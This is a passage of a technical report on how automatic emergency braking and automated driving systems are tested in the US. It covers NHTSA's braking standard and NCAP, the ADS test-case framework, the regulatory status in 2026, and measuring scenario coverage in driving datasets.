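Suppose a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 80 km/h, or 22.2 m/s, and can brake at 8 m/s², which is a hard stop on dry pavement. Then:

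stopping distance = v² / (2a) = 22.2² / (2 × 8) ≈ 31 m

latest time to brake = v / (2a) = 22.2 / (2 × 8) ≈ 1.4 s before impact

"Before impact" here means before the car would hit the vehicle if it kept its speed. Braking takes 2.8 seconds. Brakes also need time to build up pressure. If that takes 0.3 seconds, the system has to trigger them about 1.7 seconds before impact, when the car is about 38 meters from the vehicle.

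The test with a braking vehicle ahead can be as demanding. If both vehicles travel at 80 km/h with a 12-meter gap and the one ahead brakes at 0.5 g, the car behind must reach full braking within about 1.4 seconds of that moment to avoid a collision.

High speeds are hard because the system must brake while the driver might still steer around the obstacle. The faster the car is going, the longer before impact it must start braking, in proportion to its speed, while the time needed to steer around an obstacle hardly changes. Moving 2 meters sideways at 5 m/s² takes roughly 0.9 seconds at any speed. At 40 km/h, the last chance to brake comes 0.7 seconds before impact, when it is already too late to swerve, so a system that waits until then can be fairly sure that the driver has missed the danger. At 80 km/h, it must act 1.4 seconds before impact, when an attentive driver might still be about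 to change lanes. Braking early enough to pass the test therefore means sometimes braking when the driver would have avoided the obstacle anyway.

Carmakers have asked a court to overturn the standard, arguing that avoiding contact at up to 100 km/h is unrealistic, as The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request* reported. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs 48 meters to stop from that speed, so the stop is physically possible. Above 80 km/h, the test driver also brakes. The objection is stronger if it is about the difficulty of recognizing the danger in time without too many false alarms.

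Ordinary driving almost never includes the moment when the system must act. A driver who brakes comfortably from 80 km/h, at 3 m/s², starts 82 meters from the stopped vehicle and has slowed to 49 km/h with 31 meters to go. Even thousands of recordings of stops like this wouldn't include a frame in which the car is 31 meters away and still traveling at 80 km/h.

A search for a low time to collision would return this comfortable stop, because the time to collision falls below 1.4 seconds once the car has slowed to 30 km/h. The deceleration needed to stop in time, v² / (2 × distance), distinguishes the stop from the test better. It stays at 3 m/s² throughout the comfortable stop but has reached 8 m/s² at the critical moment in the test.

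Yanagisawa and colleagues describe a carmaker's study in which 110 vehicles covered 1.44 million miles in Indianapolis in a year. The study produced 1,762 videos of potential conflicts with pedestrians, or about one every 820 miles. On average, the conflicts began 4.43 seconds before a collision would have occurred. With that much time, a driver travelling at 50 km/h needs to brake at only 1.6 m/s² to stop in time.

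### Pedestrians, lanes and blind spots

NHTSA's pedestrian tests focus on a car traveling straight while someone crosses the road or is in the road along the car's path. In one crossing test, an obstruction hides the pedestrian at first. The standard's tests in darkness use the low beams and, separately, the high beams. Section S8 of the standard lists the speeds for each case.

The choice of straight-ahead cases makes sense if the aim is to prevent deaths. Yanagisawa and colleagues broke down the crashes from 2011 and 2012 that a forward-facing pedestrian system might address:

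| Car and pedestrian | Share of addressable crashes | Share of addressable fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Car straight, pedestrian crossing | 35.5% | 64% |
| Car straight, pedestrian along the road | 14.0% | 28% |
| Car turning left, pedestrian crossing | 29.4% | 4% |
| Car turning right, pedestrian crossing | 10.7% | 1% |

Turning cars account for 40 percent of the crashes but only 5 percent of the fatal ones. A developer of a city delivery vehicle, which turns often and slowly, may still want to test turning scenarios.

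The same analysis used a narrow definition of "addressable" that kept only about 21,000 of the 62,917 police-reported pedestrian crashes a year, and about 2,200 of the 3,337 fatal ones. The two straight-ahead cases therefore make up about 17 percent of the original crashes and 60 percent of the original fatal crashes, well below their shares in the table.

Evidence from real crashes supports testing with a driver who does nothing. In a study of 243 German pedestrian crashes that Yanagisawa and colleagues summarize, drivers had braked for an average of 0.67 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for a simulated automatic system. Nearly 80 percent of the estimated reduction in deaths came from crashes in which the driver hadn't braked. These estimates come from reconstructed crashes and depend on the assumed system, but they suggest that automatic braking helps most when the driver doesn't brake.

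Standard No. 127 does not cover lane keeping or blind-spot systems. NCAP will give separate check marks for lane keeping assist, which steers a drifting car back into its lane; blind spot warning; and blind spot intervention, which acts if the driver starts to change lanes despite the warning. The maneuvers, speeds and pass criteria are in sections VI and VII of the 2024 notice. NHTSA has since tested the procedures on model year 2025 cars to correct errors and ambiguities, so laboratories should use the current versions.

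### The rules in late 2026

Congress ordered a braking standard in 2021, and NHTSA published it in May 2024. The following month, carmakers petitioned for changes. NHTSA's response, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in the obstructed pedestrian test but rejected the other requests. The head of the carmakers' trade group called this a "disastrous decision", according to the National Law Review.

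In January 2025 the group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the standard. The next month, the court put the case on hold while the new administration reconsidered the rule. NHTSA (2025) also delayed the effective date of the 2024 amendments to March 20, 2025. The amended text became law on that date, but the deadline for building compliant cars didn't change.

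The 2029 deadline is still in force, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The two-year extension announced in November 2026 is only a proposal, although the headline of NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reads as if it were settled. The tests themselves could also change. The proposal would clarify the tolerances on test speeds and add a procedure for checking that a car detects its own malfunctions, and NHTSA wants data on false activations and on whether the requirements are practicable.

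NHTSA supports the delay with early NCAP tests, in which model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the extension "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The group finds it odd that the government is speeding up the deployment of autonomous vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking. The test results show that many cars aren't ready, but they don't show whether manufacturers would be ready by 2029 if the deadline stayed.

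NCAP's schedule has slipped too. NHTSA planned to introduce the new tests with model year 2026 but postponed them to model year 2027 after carmakers asked for more time (Federal Register, 2025). For 2026, it offered manufacturers credit for the new systems if they attested that their cars passed. In May 2026 it proposed adding rear automatic braking for pedestrians, and it extended the comment period to August 26 (NHTSA, 2026). A further proposal in August would delay a combined crash avoidance rating by another year, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026).

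### Crash types without a test

The next table matches the tests to the pre-crash types, using the 2004 shares. The match is approximate, because a car that passes a lane-keeping test on a track may still run off some roads where drivers drift.

| Pre-crash types | Share of crashes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle stopped, decelerating, or at lower constant speed | 27.1% | Standard No. 127 and NCAP |
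| Pedestrian without prior vehicle maneuver | 0.7% | Standard No. 127 and NCAP |
| Road departure and opposite direction, both without a maneuver; drifting | 9.3% | Lane keeping, NCAP only |
| Changing lanes | 5.7% | Blind spot, NCAP only |
| Crossing paths at junctions (7 types) | 24.3% | None |
| Control loss (2 types) | 10.6% | None here; stability control has its own standard, No. 126 |
| Animal (2 types) | 5.5% | None |
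| Turning, same direction | 3.7% | None |
| Backing into another vehicle | 2.2% | None; the proposed rear test concerns pedestrians |
| Pedalcyclist (2 types) | 0.7% | None |

On this generous count, the tests involve crash types that make up about 43 percent of crashes. The largest gap is at junctions, because neither program includes a crossing-path crash. An automatic braking system may well help when another car pulls out in front, but a check mark in NHTSA's ratings is not evidence that it will.

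NHTSA may add braking tests for cyclists and motorcyclists next. Its *Roadmap for Mid-Term Potential Updates to NCAP Evaluations* listed tests for both, but only for riders traveling along the car's path. Such tests would not cover a left turn across an oncoming motorcycle, the most common pattern Kusano and colleagues found in fatal crashes between passenger vehicles and motorcycles.

### Few tests, and tuning to them

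With a small set of exact tests, NHTSA can compare cars, show a manufacturer precisely why its car failed, and give manufacturers a clear target. When NCAP added forward collision warning in 2011, about 6 percent of vehicles had a system that met its criteria. By 2023, 92 percent did. For crash imminent braking, the share rose from under 5 percent in 2017 to over 80 percent of model year 2023 vehicles. NHTSA cites these figures in the Federal Register as evidence that check marks work. The figures reflect both more cars having the systems and more of the systems passing, and they don't measure crashes prevented.

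The objection is that manufacturers will build for the test. A developer who knows that the car will meet one type of dummy at 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 km/h has an incentive to get those runs right first. Most recent cars had passed the old, easier tests, but model year 2025 cars had trouble with the new ones. That is consistent with this worry, but also with a simpler explanation, that braking from high speed or in the dark is harder. Distinguishing the two would require tests of similar difficulty with unfamiliar details, such as a different target or a slight bend.

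The standard's variable speeds and gaps make it harder to tune a system narrowly to the test, but much of the scene stays fixed: the road is straight, with no bridges or signs overhead, and the sensors are clean. The rules also exclude rain, fog and driving toward a low sun, conditions in which some systems stop working. Yanagisawa and colleagues cite a US survey on why pedestrian systems deactivated, in which 80 percent of respondents named low sun, 44 percent heavy precipitation and 17 percent fog.

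The false-alarm test is even narrower, since it uses only a steel plate. Land Line reported that truck drivers have complained of automatic brakes reacting to the shadow of an overpass or to guardrails on a curve. Neither situation resembles the steel-plate test, although trucks differ from cars.

Carmakers also complain that NCAP's pass-or-fail marks give them little reason to improve a car once it has passed, because a car that stops with 3 centimeters to spare gets the same credit as one that stops with 3 meters. NHTSA agreed that comparative ratings would be useful but replied that buyers can meanwhile compare how many check marks each car has.

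Even a perfect result is weak evidence against rare failures. If a car makes 34 approaches without contact, and the approaches are independent and equally hard, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 8 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. These tests are therefore best used as a minimum. A development program should keep NHTSA's tests unchanged, so that the results stay comparable, and add tests that vary the speeds, targets, light and road shape.

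### Systems that steer and control speed together

Many cars now combine adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the vehicle ahead, with steering that keeps the car in its lane. NHTSA's tests only partly cover these Level 2 systems.

Under Standard No. 127, a laboratory may run the vehicle tests with adaptive cruise control switched on. The car must still avoid contact, but it does not have to sound a warning. This checks whether the speed control can handle a stopped, slower or braking vehicle on a straight track. NCAP will check whether lane keeping assist corrects a drift. Neither program tests steering and speed control together, for example by having the car follow another vehicle into a bend where the lane markings disappear.

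When a Level 2 system reaches its limits, safety depends on whether the driver is ready to take over, which neither program tests. According to PolicyRisk, NHTSA's proposed schedule would not add monitoring for drowsy drivers to NCAP until model year 2036.

For now, the agency learns about these systems largely from crashes. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Extends Self-Driving Crash Report Requests* (2026) describes a proposal to keep collecting crash reports on driver assistance and automated driving for another three years. These reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. But they come only after a crash, and without the number of miles driven with the system on, they can't show how often it fails.

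## Testing automated driving: NHTSA's test-case framework and planned standard

An ADS operates without a human driver, so its tests have to cover whatever the vehicle may need to do, including pulling over when a sensor fails. The 2018 framework that Thorn and colleagues wrote for NHTSA offers a way to organize such tests.

Researchers developing NHTSA's test-case framework collected 24 automated driving products and concepts, from Audi's traffic-jam system to Waymo's robotaxi, and sorted them into seven categories. They then examined three of these in detail: a Level 3 system for traffic jams, a Level 3 system for highways, and a Level 4 ride-hailing vehicle. For each one, they considered where it would drive, what it would encounter there, how it should respond and how it might fail. They turned the answers into four checklists, and a test scenario combines entries from all four.

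| Part of the scenario | Main entries |
|---|---|
| Maneuver | Maintain speed, follow a car, stay centered in the lane, change lanes, merge, use ramps, park, turn around; get through intersections, roundabouts, crosswalks and work zones |
| Operational design domain | Physical infrastructure, operational constraints (speed limits and traffic), objects, connectivity, environmental conditions, zones |
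| Object and event detection and response | Other road users, animals and debris, signs and signals, emergency vehicles and school buses, with a suitable response to each |
| Failure behavior | *Fail-safe*: hand over to a human, stop in the lane, or leave the lane and park. *Fail-operational*: rely more on another sensor, slow down, or continue with fewer maneuvers or in fewer conditions |

An ADS uses fail-safe behavior when it can no longer drive, and fail-operational behavior when it can continue for a while with reduced abilities. The right choice depends on the situation, since stopping in the lane may be fine in a traffic jam but dangerous on a fast highway.

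A behavioral competency usually combines a maneuver with a detection and a response, such as noticing a school bus and stopping for it. Thorn and colleagues drew on a list of minimum competencies from PATH, a transportation research program at the University of California, and on NHTSA's pre-crash types for two-vehicle crashes. The framework therefore includes both situations from the crash data and situations that rarely lead to a crash.

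### The operational design domain

The developer of an ADS decides its operational design domain (ODD). Thorn and colleagues provide a checklist for describing it and fill it in for their three systems. The traffic-jam system, for example, works on divided highways and in managed lanes such as carpool lanes, but not on ramps, city streets or rural roads.

Some checklist entries, such as whether a road is divided, are easy to check. Weather is harder because the checklist grades rain from light to heavy, and Thorn and colleagues acknowledge that such grades still need objective measurements. A laboratory can't test whether an ADS stops automated driving in "heavy rain" until someone defines the term with a number.

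An ADS should also detect when it is about to leave its ODD, so the boundary needs its own tests. A robotaxi that isn't built for fog must detect fog and find a safe place to stop. In draft rules from 2017, California went further and asked manufacturers to certify that their vehicles could not drive themselves outside the stated ODD.

The National Society of Professional Engineers objected that SAE's descriptions of these domains were too broad, because a single trip may take a vehicle through many smaller domains, such as a toll plaza. Temporary changes add to the problem, since a developer can use a map to exclude mountain roads, but a road crew can close a lane overnight on any street in the remaining area. Even an ADS that isn't meant to drive through work zones has to recognize one in time to avoid it.

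Low-speed shuttles perform nearly all of the maneuvers in the framework, but at less than 25 mph and often on a fixed route, so a longer list of maneuvers doesn't necessarily mean a harder driving task.

### A lane closure as a complete test

In the example below, a laboratory tests how a Level 4 ride-hailing vehicle handles a closed lane. The test follows the framework's four parts, but the values are illustrative and don't come from NHTSA.

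| Part | Values |
|---|---|
| Maneuver | Navigate a work zone: move from the right lane to the left before the cones begin |
| ODD: road | Straight, level divided road with two lanes in each direction; dry asphalt |
| ODD: limits and traffic | 72 km/h (20 m/s), falling to 54 km/h (15 m/s) at the first cone; one other car |
| ODD: conditions | Daylight, no rain |
| ODD: zone and connectivity | Right lane closed; the vehicle's stored map shows it open, and no electronic alert gives warning |
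| Objects and events | Warning sign 300 m before the first cone; cones that narrow the right lane to nothing over 160 m; a dummy worker behind them; a car in the left lane, 60 m ahead of the ADS when the ADS passes the sign, moving at a steady 15 m/s |
| Expected response | Slow down, merge behind the other car, keep to the lower limit |
| Failure | None in the first set of runs; in the second set, the front laser scanner stops working 200 m before the first cone |
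| Pass | No contact with anything; in the left lane, or stopped, before the first cone; no braking above 3 m/s²; after the scanner fails, a lower speed or a stop clear of traffic |

If the ADS stays at 20 m/s, it reaches the first cone 15 seconds after the sign. It closes on the other car at 5 m/s and catches up with that car's rear bumper after 12 seconds. By then the ADS is 60 meters from the cones and can't merge.

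An ADS that correctly interprets the sign avoids this easily. Braking at a gentle 1.5 m/s², it slows to 15 m/s in 3.3 seconds, while the gap shrinks only from 60 to about 52 meters. It can then move into the left lane more than 3 seconds behind the car ahead.

Now suppose the ADS relies on its map and reacts only when it recognizes the cones. If it recognizes them 80 meters away, it is 5 meters behind the other car and can still stop by braking at v² / (2 × distance) = 20² / (2 × 80) = 2.5 m/s². At 30 meters, the other car is alongside and stopping requires 6.7 m/s². The ADS may avoid the cones, but it exceeds the braking limit and fails. To pass by stopping, it must begin braking at least 67 meters from the first cone.

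A vehicle fails if it hits the dummy worker even once. A single instance of hard braking may be less informative, because braking hard is sometimes the right response to another driver. A laboratory could reasonably limit how often it happens, but would then need many runs to measure the rate.

### How the combinations multiply

The lane closure is only one combination. A modest version of the checklists might have 16 maneuvers, 5 types of road, 4 kinds of weather, 3 levels of light, 3 levels of traffic, 10 objects or events, and 4 failure states, counting "no failure" as one of them:

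16 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 10 × 4 = 115,200 scenarios

Running all 115,200 test cases once on a track, at 15 minutes each, would take 28,800 hours, or more than 14 years of eight-hour working days. Testing each case at five speeds would raise the number of tests to 576,000.

Many of these combinations make no sense, such as a roundabout on a freeway. The checklists also overlap, since a work zone appears as a maneuver, a zone within the ODD and a collection of objects. The ODD rules out many more combinations. The traffic-jam system needs only three maneuvers (maintaining speed, following a car and staying centered in its lane), on one type of road and at one level of traffic. The same multiplication gives 3 × 4 × 3 × 10 × 4 = 1,440 combinations.

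Engineers can reduce the number much further by testing every *pair* of entries at least once instead of every full combination. With the figures above, this takes at least 16 × 10 = 160 tests, because each of the 16 maneuvers must be tested with each of the 10 objects or events. However, these tests could easily miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide, such as cones, a low sun and a car alongside.

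Some scenarios also matter more than others. ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, an international standard for Level 3 systems and above, gives frequency, criticality and complexity as examples of criteria for evaluating test cases. A scenario can rank high on one criterion and low on another. For example, a lane closure where a worker steps into the open lane is critical but rare, while a closure with no traffic is common and simple.

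Thorn and colleagues divide the testing among simulation, closed tracks and public roads. For the lane closure, engineers could run thousands of simulations, varying the cone spacing, the gap to the other car and the moment of the sensor failure. They would then stage the hardest cases on a track, along with some ordinary ones to check the simulator's predictions. This check is necessary because a simulated camera may detect simulated cones more easily than a real camera detects dirty, real cones.

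Road tests expose vehicles to situations that nobody thought to simulate. As Thorn and colleagues point out, cones in a work zone may replace the double yellow line, and a worker's hand signals may override a traffic light. But testers can't choose when these situations occur, and they can't ethically stage a dangerous one among the public. A vehicle may have a clean record over many miles only because it met few difficult work zones.

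### From checklists to reproducible scenarios

Two laboratories testing "navigate a work zone" could build very different tests, so NHTSA has tried in later research to make the descriptions more exact. NHTSA's *Refining Testable Cases and Scenarios* develops the test cases for Level 3 through Level 5 concepts. In *An Approach for the Selection and Description of Elements*, Rao, Deosthale and colleagues (2021) studied what information a scenario description needs for someone else to reproduce the scenario.

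Scenarios can be described at three levels of detail. A *functional* scenario is a description in words, such as "the vehicle approaches a closed lane with traffic beside it". A *logical* scenario gives each quantity a range, such as 10 to 20 m/s for the vehicle's speed and 0 to 100 meters for the gap to the other car. A *concrete* scenario fixes every value, as the table above does. Each functional scenario covers a practically unlimited number of concrete ones, so a claim to have tested "the work-zone scenario" means little without the ranges and the number of runs.

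Rao and colleagues sort the necessary information into five groups: how the scenario starts, the environment, the main other vehicle, the surrounding traffic and the status of the vehicle under test. They also consider triggers, the conditions that set off an event during the run. The choice of trigger can change a test considerably. In the lane closure, the scanner fails when the vehicle is 200 meters from the cones. If it failed 5 seconds after the sign instead, an ADS that had slowed down promptly would be farther from the cones at that moment and so have an easier test.

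The 2021 report covers five sample scenarios: a rear-end conflict, a vehicle ahead changing lanes, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, crossing paths, and a merge. The researchers started from existing track procedures where they could and adapted them to ADS. Rao, Salaani and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach for the Selection and Description of Elements*, Part II, added six more:

- a stopped vehicle that suddenly comes into view;
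- straight crossing paths;
- opposing traffic;
- parking and reversing;
- work zones;
- emergency vehicles and school buses.

The second report goes beyond the national crash statistics to review crash reports that companies testing automated vehicles had filed in California, research on why these vehicles' automated systems disengage, and federal investigations of individual crashes. In one of those crashes, in Culver City in 2018, a car using driver assistance ran into a stationary fire truck.

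In NHTSA's braking test for driver assistance, the stopped vehicle is in plain view the whole time, so a competent ADS would slow down early and the laboratory would learn little about its emergency braking. The new scenario solves this problem by having a car ahead block the view and then change lanes, suddenly revealing the stopped vehicle. If an ADS traveling at 20 m/s first sees the stopped vehicle from 60 meters away and needs half a second to react, it has 50 meters left and must brake at 4 m/s², which is firm but possible.

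The difficulty now depends partly on how the ADS was already driving. An ADS that keeps a longer gap to the car ahead will have more room when that car moves aside. This is good driving and should count in its favor, but it means that two systems may face quite different emergencies in the same test. The laboratory can let each ADS choose its own gap, which tests the whole behavior, or make the stopped vehicle appear at a fixed distance, which tests only the reaction.

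### Construction zones, school buses and first responders

The failures that drew NHTSA's attention in 2026 all belong to categories its researchers had already listed. The 2018 framework lists "Navigate Work Zone" as a maneuver and includes a sample test in which the vehicle meets an oncoming school bus on a straight road at 25 mph. The 2023 report has scenarios for all three situations. None of the three has a separate entry among the crash types, for reasons that differ somewhat in each case.

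An analyst who uses the 2007 rules classifies crashes in construction zones by how the vehicles moved. If a car runs into a queue beside a line of cones, the crash is a rear-end crash, and the cones are a circumstance that doesn't affect the type. A developer could therefore test every rear-end type on a normal road and never find out that the ADS treats a closed lane as open. Waymo's problem was serious enough that the company suspended freeway operations and recalled thousands of vehicles, according to Stillman.

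Checklists can overstate how well a vehicle handles work zones. In 2018, Thorn and colleagues marked work-zone navigation as "demonstrated" for all eleven ride-hailing concepts they examined, including Waymo's, relying largely on public material such as company websites, press releases and videos. A video of a vehicle getting through one work zone shows that it can perform the maneuver, but not that it can do so reliably across thousands of layouts. A test program needs to vary work zones at least as much as Rao and colleagues do. They vary how much the road departs from the map, the traffic control devices and the type of road.

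A car that passes a stopped school bus usually doesn't crash, so the violation doesn't appear in a crash database, but the car can still fail a test for it. The rule is clear, and a laboratory needs only a bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out to check whether the vehicle stops.

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to ADS developers about vehicles that sometimes failed to yield to first responders, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026). He warned that a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public", as quoted in Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Firefighters can tell a human driver who is blocking their engine to move, but they may have to move an empty robotaxi themselves. Morrison told Stillman that "they're not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off".

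The harm in such a case may fall on someone in a burning building several streets away. No crash occurs, and the robotaxi may be standing still, which counts as safe in most tests. The 2023 report illustrates four cases, in which the emergency vehicle is stationary, coming from behind, coming the other way, or approaching an intersection. All four concern the emergency vehicle's position. A fuller set would also check what the ADS does after the crew arrives, for example whether it obeys an officer's hand signals, keeps off a fire hose, and lets someone move the vehicle quickly.

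A developer who uses both the crash types and the competencies will still miss some situations. Recalls, complaints and remote-assistance logs are worth adding because they can include problems that didn't end in a crash.

### What is in force in late 2026

No federal standard tests whether an ADS can drive competently in traffic. NHTSA plans one, but it has not published even draft requirements.

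| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Does it bind ADS developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal safety standards for vehicles and their equipment | In force | Yes, unless NHTSA grants an exemption |
| Defect investigations, recalls and crash reporting | In force | Yes |
| State laws on automated vehicles | In force, and different from state to state | Yes, in each state |
| The 2018 framework and the later scenario reports | Published research | No |
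| National strategy for automated vehicles | Published September 3, 2026, as guidance | No |
| ADS performance assessment (RIN 2127-AM99) | Planned | Not yet |
| Changes to braking and lighting standards for driverless vehicles | Proposed | Not yet |
| AV STEP | Withdrawn June 2026 | No; it never took effect |

NHTSA expects the planned rulemaking (RIN 2127-AM99) to identify competencies and to address how a company intends its vehicles to operate and in which areas the ADS would be the sole driver. The agency would also choose measures to predict and track the safety results for each competency. If vehicles pass the school-bus test but still drive past stopped school buses in service, NHTSA should be able to see from the tracking data that the test is too easy or too unlike real streets.

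NHTSA scheduled the first step, an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, for October 2026. An agency uses such a notice to seek views and need not include any draft requirements. A proposal, another round of comments and a final rule would normally follow. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), published on November 19, lists the agency's recent tire and lighting actions and a December workshop on ADS but doesn't mention this notice, so NHTSA had probably missed the October date.

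Morrison told Stillman that officials want to finish the new requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, which leaves little more than two years. The braking standard took about two and a half years from Congress's order to the final rule, even though it covered a much narrower task and NHTSA had run similar tests for years. Manufacturers will also need time to comply after a final rule, so the ADS standard is unlikely to affect vehicles on sale before the end of the decade, although the date could move earlier or later.

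Some of the technical work will happen outside the agency, through a three-year, $5 million partnership between NHTSA and SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of the engineering society SAE. The partnership will support a national performance standard that would replace differing state rules (Holland & Knight, 2026). NHTSA is also updating its federal ADS guidance for the first time since 2017. The update's topics include emergency responders, remote assistance, procedures after a crash, and safety management systems, which are the processes a company uses to find and control risks.

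The Department of Transportation's September 2026 strategy previews further regulatory action but creates no new obligations, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles*. Most of NHTSA's formally proposed changes concern equipment. One would remove the requirement for a manual brake pedal in vehicles that no human will drive. Another, published in October, would relax rules on manual lighting controls and set a standard for optional cyan lamps that show when an automated driving system is driving, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*. These changes would make driverless vehicles easier to sell but would not test how well they drive.

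NHTSA has dropped the ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program (AV STEP). Companies that joined this voluntary program would have had to report to the agency and disclose information to the public in exchange for possible exemptions from federal standards (Crowell, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

Articles disagree about when NHTSA proposed the *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2024) because the agency's chief counsel signed the proposal on December 19, 2024, but the Federal Register published it on January 15, 2025. The publication date is the one to cite, and NHTSA uses it in the withdrawal notice. Articles also differ by a day on the withdrawal, which Venable dates June 25, 2026, and Crowell dates June 26. NHTSA attributed the withdrawal to its own reevaluation, the comments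 it had received and progress on its other ADS work.

### Fixed tests or a safety case

Regulators could assess an ADS with a fixed set of tests, as NHTSA does for automatic braking, or ask its developer for a *safety case*. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. The developer might support it with simulations, track tests, road data, an analysis of possible failures and an account of how remote staff help a stuck vehicle.

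Fixed tests fit the 1966 Act, which requires federal standards to be objective. They also give developers the certainty Morrison wants them to have, whereas a developer can hardly be sure that a long argument will persuade an official. Outsiders can repeat a fixed test without relying on the company's data, and if a vehicle drives past a stopped school bus, the regulator can act without first debating the company's methods.

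Fixed tests work less well for an ADS than for emergency braking, however, because an ADS must handle thousands of possible situations rather than essentially one. A test for one ODD may also be meaningless in another. A freeway merge test, for example, is irrelevant to a campus shuttle. As with the braking tests, developers can also tune a system to a published layout. An ADS tuned over 10,000 simulated runs through one line of cones may pass on the track and still fail at a real work zone.

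A safety case can cover this variety because it starts from the vehicle's ODD and can include evidence that a short track test can't provide, such as how often the vehicle needs remote help. Its weakness is that the developer chooses the argument and most of the evidence. If a company hasn't considered fire hoses, its safety case will omit them, and a regulator with a small staff may not notice. Safety cases can also be hard to compare because companies may define "acceptably safe" differently.

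The two approaches can work together. *A Scenario-Based Test Selection and Scoring Methodology* (2024) proposes a way to select and score scenario tests, as part of a broader safety case being developed in Arizona, that avoids testing an infeasible number of scenarios. The tests provide evidence for particular claims in the safety case. The regulator could make that evidence more independent by choosing some of the scenarios itself and keeping their exact parameter values secret until the day of the test.

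The three problems of 2026 call for different mixes of tests and other evidence. School buses suit a fixed test because the law sets out what a driver must do and there are only a few arrangements of bus, road and traffic to check. A regulator could reasonably require every ADS that operates where school buses run to pass it. One fixed layout would prove little about how a vehicle handles construction zones, so a regulator would do better to draw layouts at random from stated ranges and also require evidence from real work zones, including how often the vehicle entered a closed lane. For first responders, a regulator would need some fixed tests, such as yielding to a siren, and also evidence about the company, such as how quickly it answers the phone, because a firefighter may need its help when a robotaxi is in the way.

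## Measuring how much of the list a dataset covers

Once a developer has a list of scenarios, checking a recorded dataset against it takes four steps:

1. Fix the list, including its version, the ego vehicle's role in each type, and the types that fall outside the ODD.
2. Write a detection rule for each type, which is a test that a program can apply to recorded positions and speeds.
3. Run the rules over all the logs and merge hits that belong to the same event.
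4. Report the number of events of each type, and add up the crash shares of the types found.

It is best to fix the list before looking at any results, because afterwards it is tempting to drop the types that were missing. NHTSA's coding rules can't be used to detect these types in recorded driving, because they rely on codes from police reports and classify only crashes. A detection rule can keep the movements that define a crash type, but it has to replace the crash with a measure of how close the road users came to crashing.

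### Three levels of coverage

A dataset can cover a crash type at three levels. The type is *expressible* if the data format includes everything needed to describe it, *present* if it occurs somewhere in the logs, and *severe* if it occurs in a form that forces an evasive response.

Any dataset with vehicle tracks and lane positions can represent a stopped lead vehicle. Practically any city recording contains examples, because cars queue at red lights, but severe cases are rare because drivers nearly always brake in good time. Logs that don't record the color of the lights can't represent running a red light, even if many drivers did so during the recording.

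The table below gives possible rules for five scenario types. The values for a braking lead vehicle and for a lane change come from *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses similar rules to check computer-generated scenarios. The other values are illustrative.

| Type | Data needed to express it | Rule for finding it |
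|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle stopped | Vehicle tracks, lanes | The ego vehicle closes on a vehicle in its lane that is moving at less than 0.5 m/s |
| Lead vehicle decelerating | Vehicle tracks, lanes | The vehicle ahead brakes harder than 2 m/s² for at least 0.4 s |
| Changing lanes | Vehicle tracks, lanes | Another vehicle moves to within 0.5 m of the center of the ego vehicle's lane, less than 15 m ahead, and stays there for 0.8 s |
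| Pedestrian without prior vehicle maneuver | Pedestrian tracks, lanes | A pedestrian enters the ego vehicle's lane while the ego vehicle drives straight on |
| Running a red light | Vehicle tracks, stop lines, state of the lights | A vehicle crosses its stop line on red and then crosses the ego vehicle's path |

To separate the severe cases in all five rows, an analyst can also require that, at some moment, the ego vehicle needs to brake at more than 4 m/s² to avoid contact. That is about half of what tires can deliver on dry pavement.

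Rules like these misclassify some events. Zeng and colleagues require the braking to last 0.4 seconds because jitter in their generated tracks could trigger a threshold applied to a single instant, and tracks from real sensors are noisy too. The severity condition can also flag a planned maneuver as an emergency. A driver who calmly changes lanes 20 meters behind a stopped bus at 50 km/h would have needed to brake at 4.8 m/s² to stop in time, so the rule flags the event even though nothing went wrong. Someone should watch a sample of the flagged events before anyone relies on the count.

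### The 37, 23 and 16 count

Zeng and colleagues counted how many of the 37 types in the 2007 typology can be represented with public data. They used nuScenes and a CommonRoad-format collection, which includes recordings of two California highways and scenarios converted from nuPlan, another large driving dataset. Of the 37 types, 23 involve another road user, and these account for 71.3 percent of crashes. The agents and maps in the public data can represent 16 of the 23, which account for 57.8 percent.

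The 14 types set aside at the start involve a single vehicle, an object, an animal or an evasive maneuver. They include both control-loss types and all three road-departure types. Zeng and colleagues create danger by changing the path of another road user, but no other road user is involved when a car slides off a wet bend. The exclusion therefore reflects their method more than a limit of the data, since a log that contains the ego vehicle's track and the edge of the road can show a road departure. A dataset audit should include these types because they make up 28.7 percent of crashes and, by the 2007 figures, about 35 percent of the functional years lost.

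Another seven types drop out between 23 and 16. Zeng and colleagues explain that two need signal states that the scenes lack, and that five need agents or maneuvers that their conversion of the data doesn't provide, such as reversing or a parked car that becomes the threat. The next table lists the seven types, identified by removing the 16 that they name from the 23. The seven shares add up to 13.5 percent, which is the difference between 71.3 and 57.8. Which obstacle applies to each type is partly inferred.

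| Type left out | Share of crashes | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
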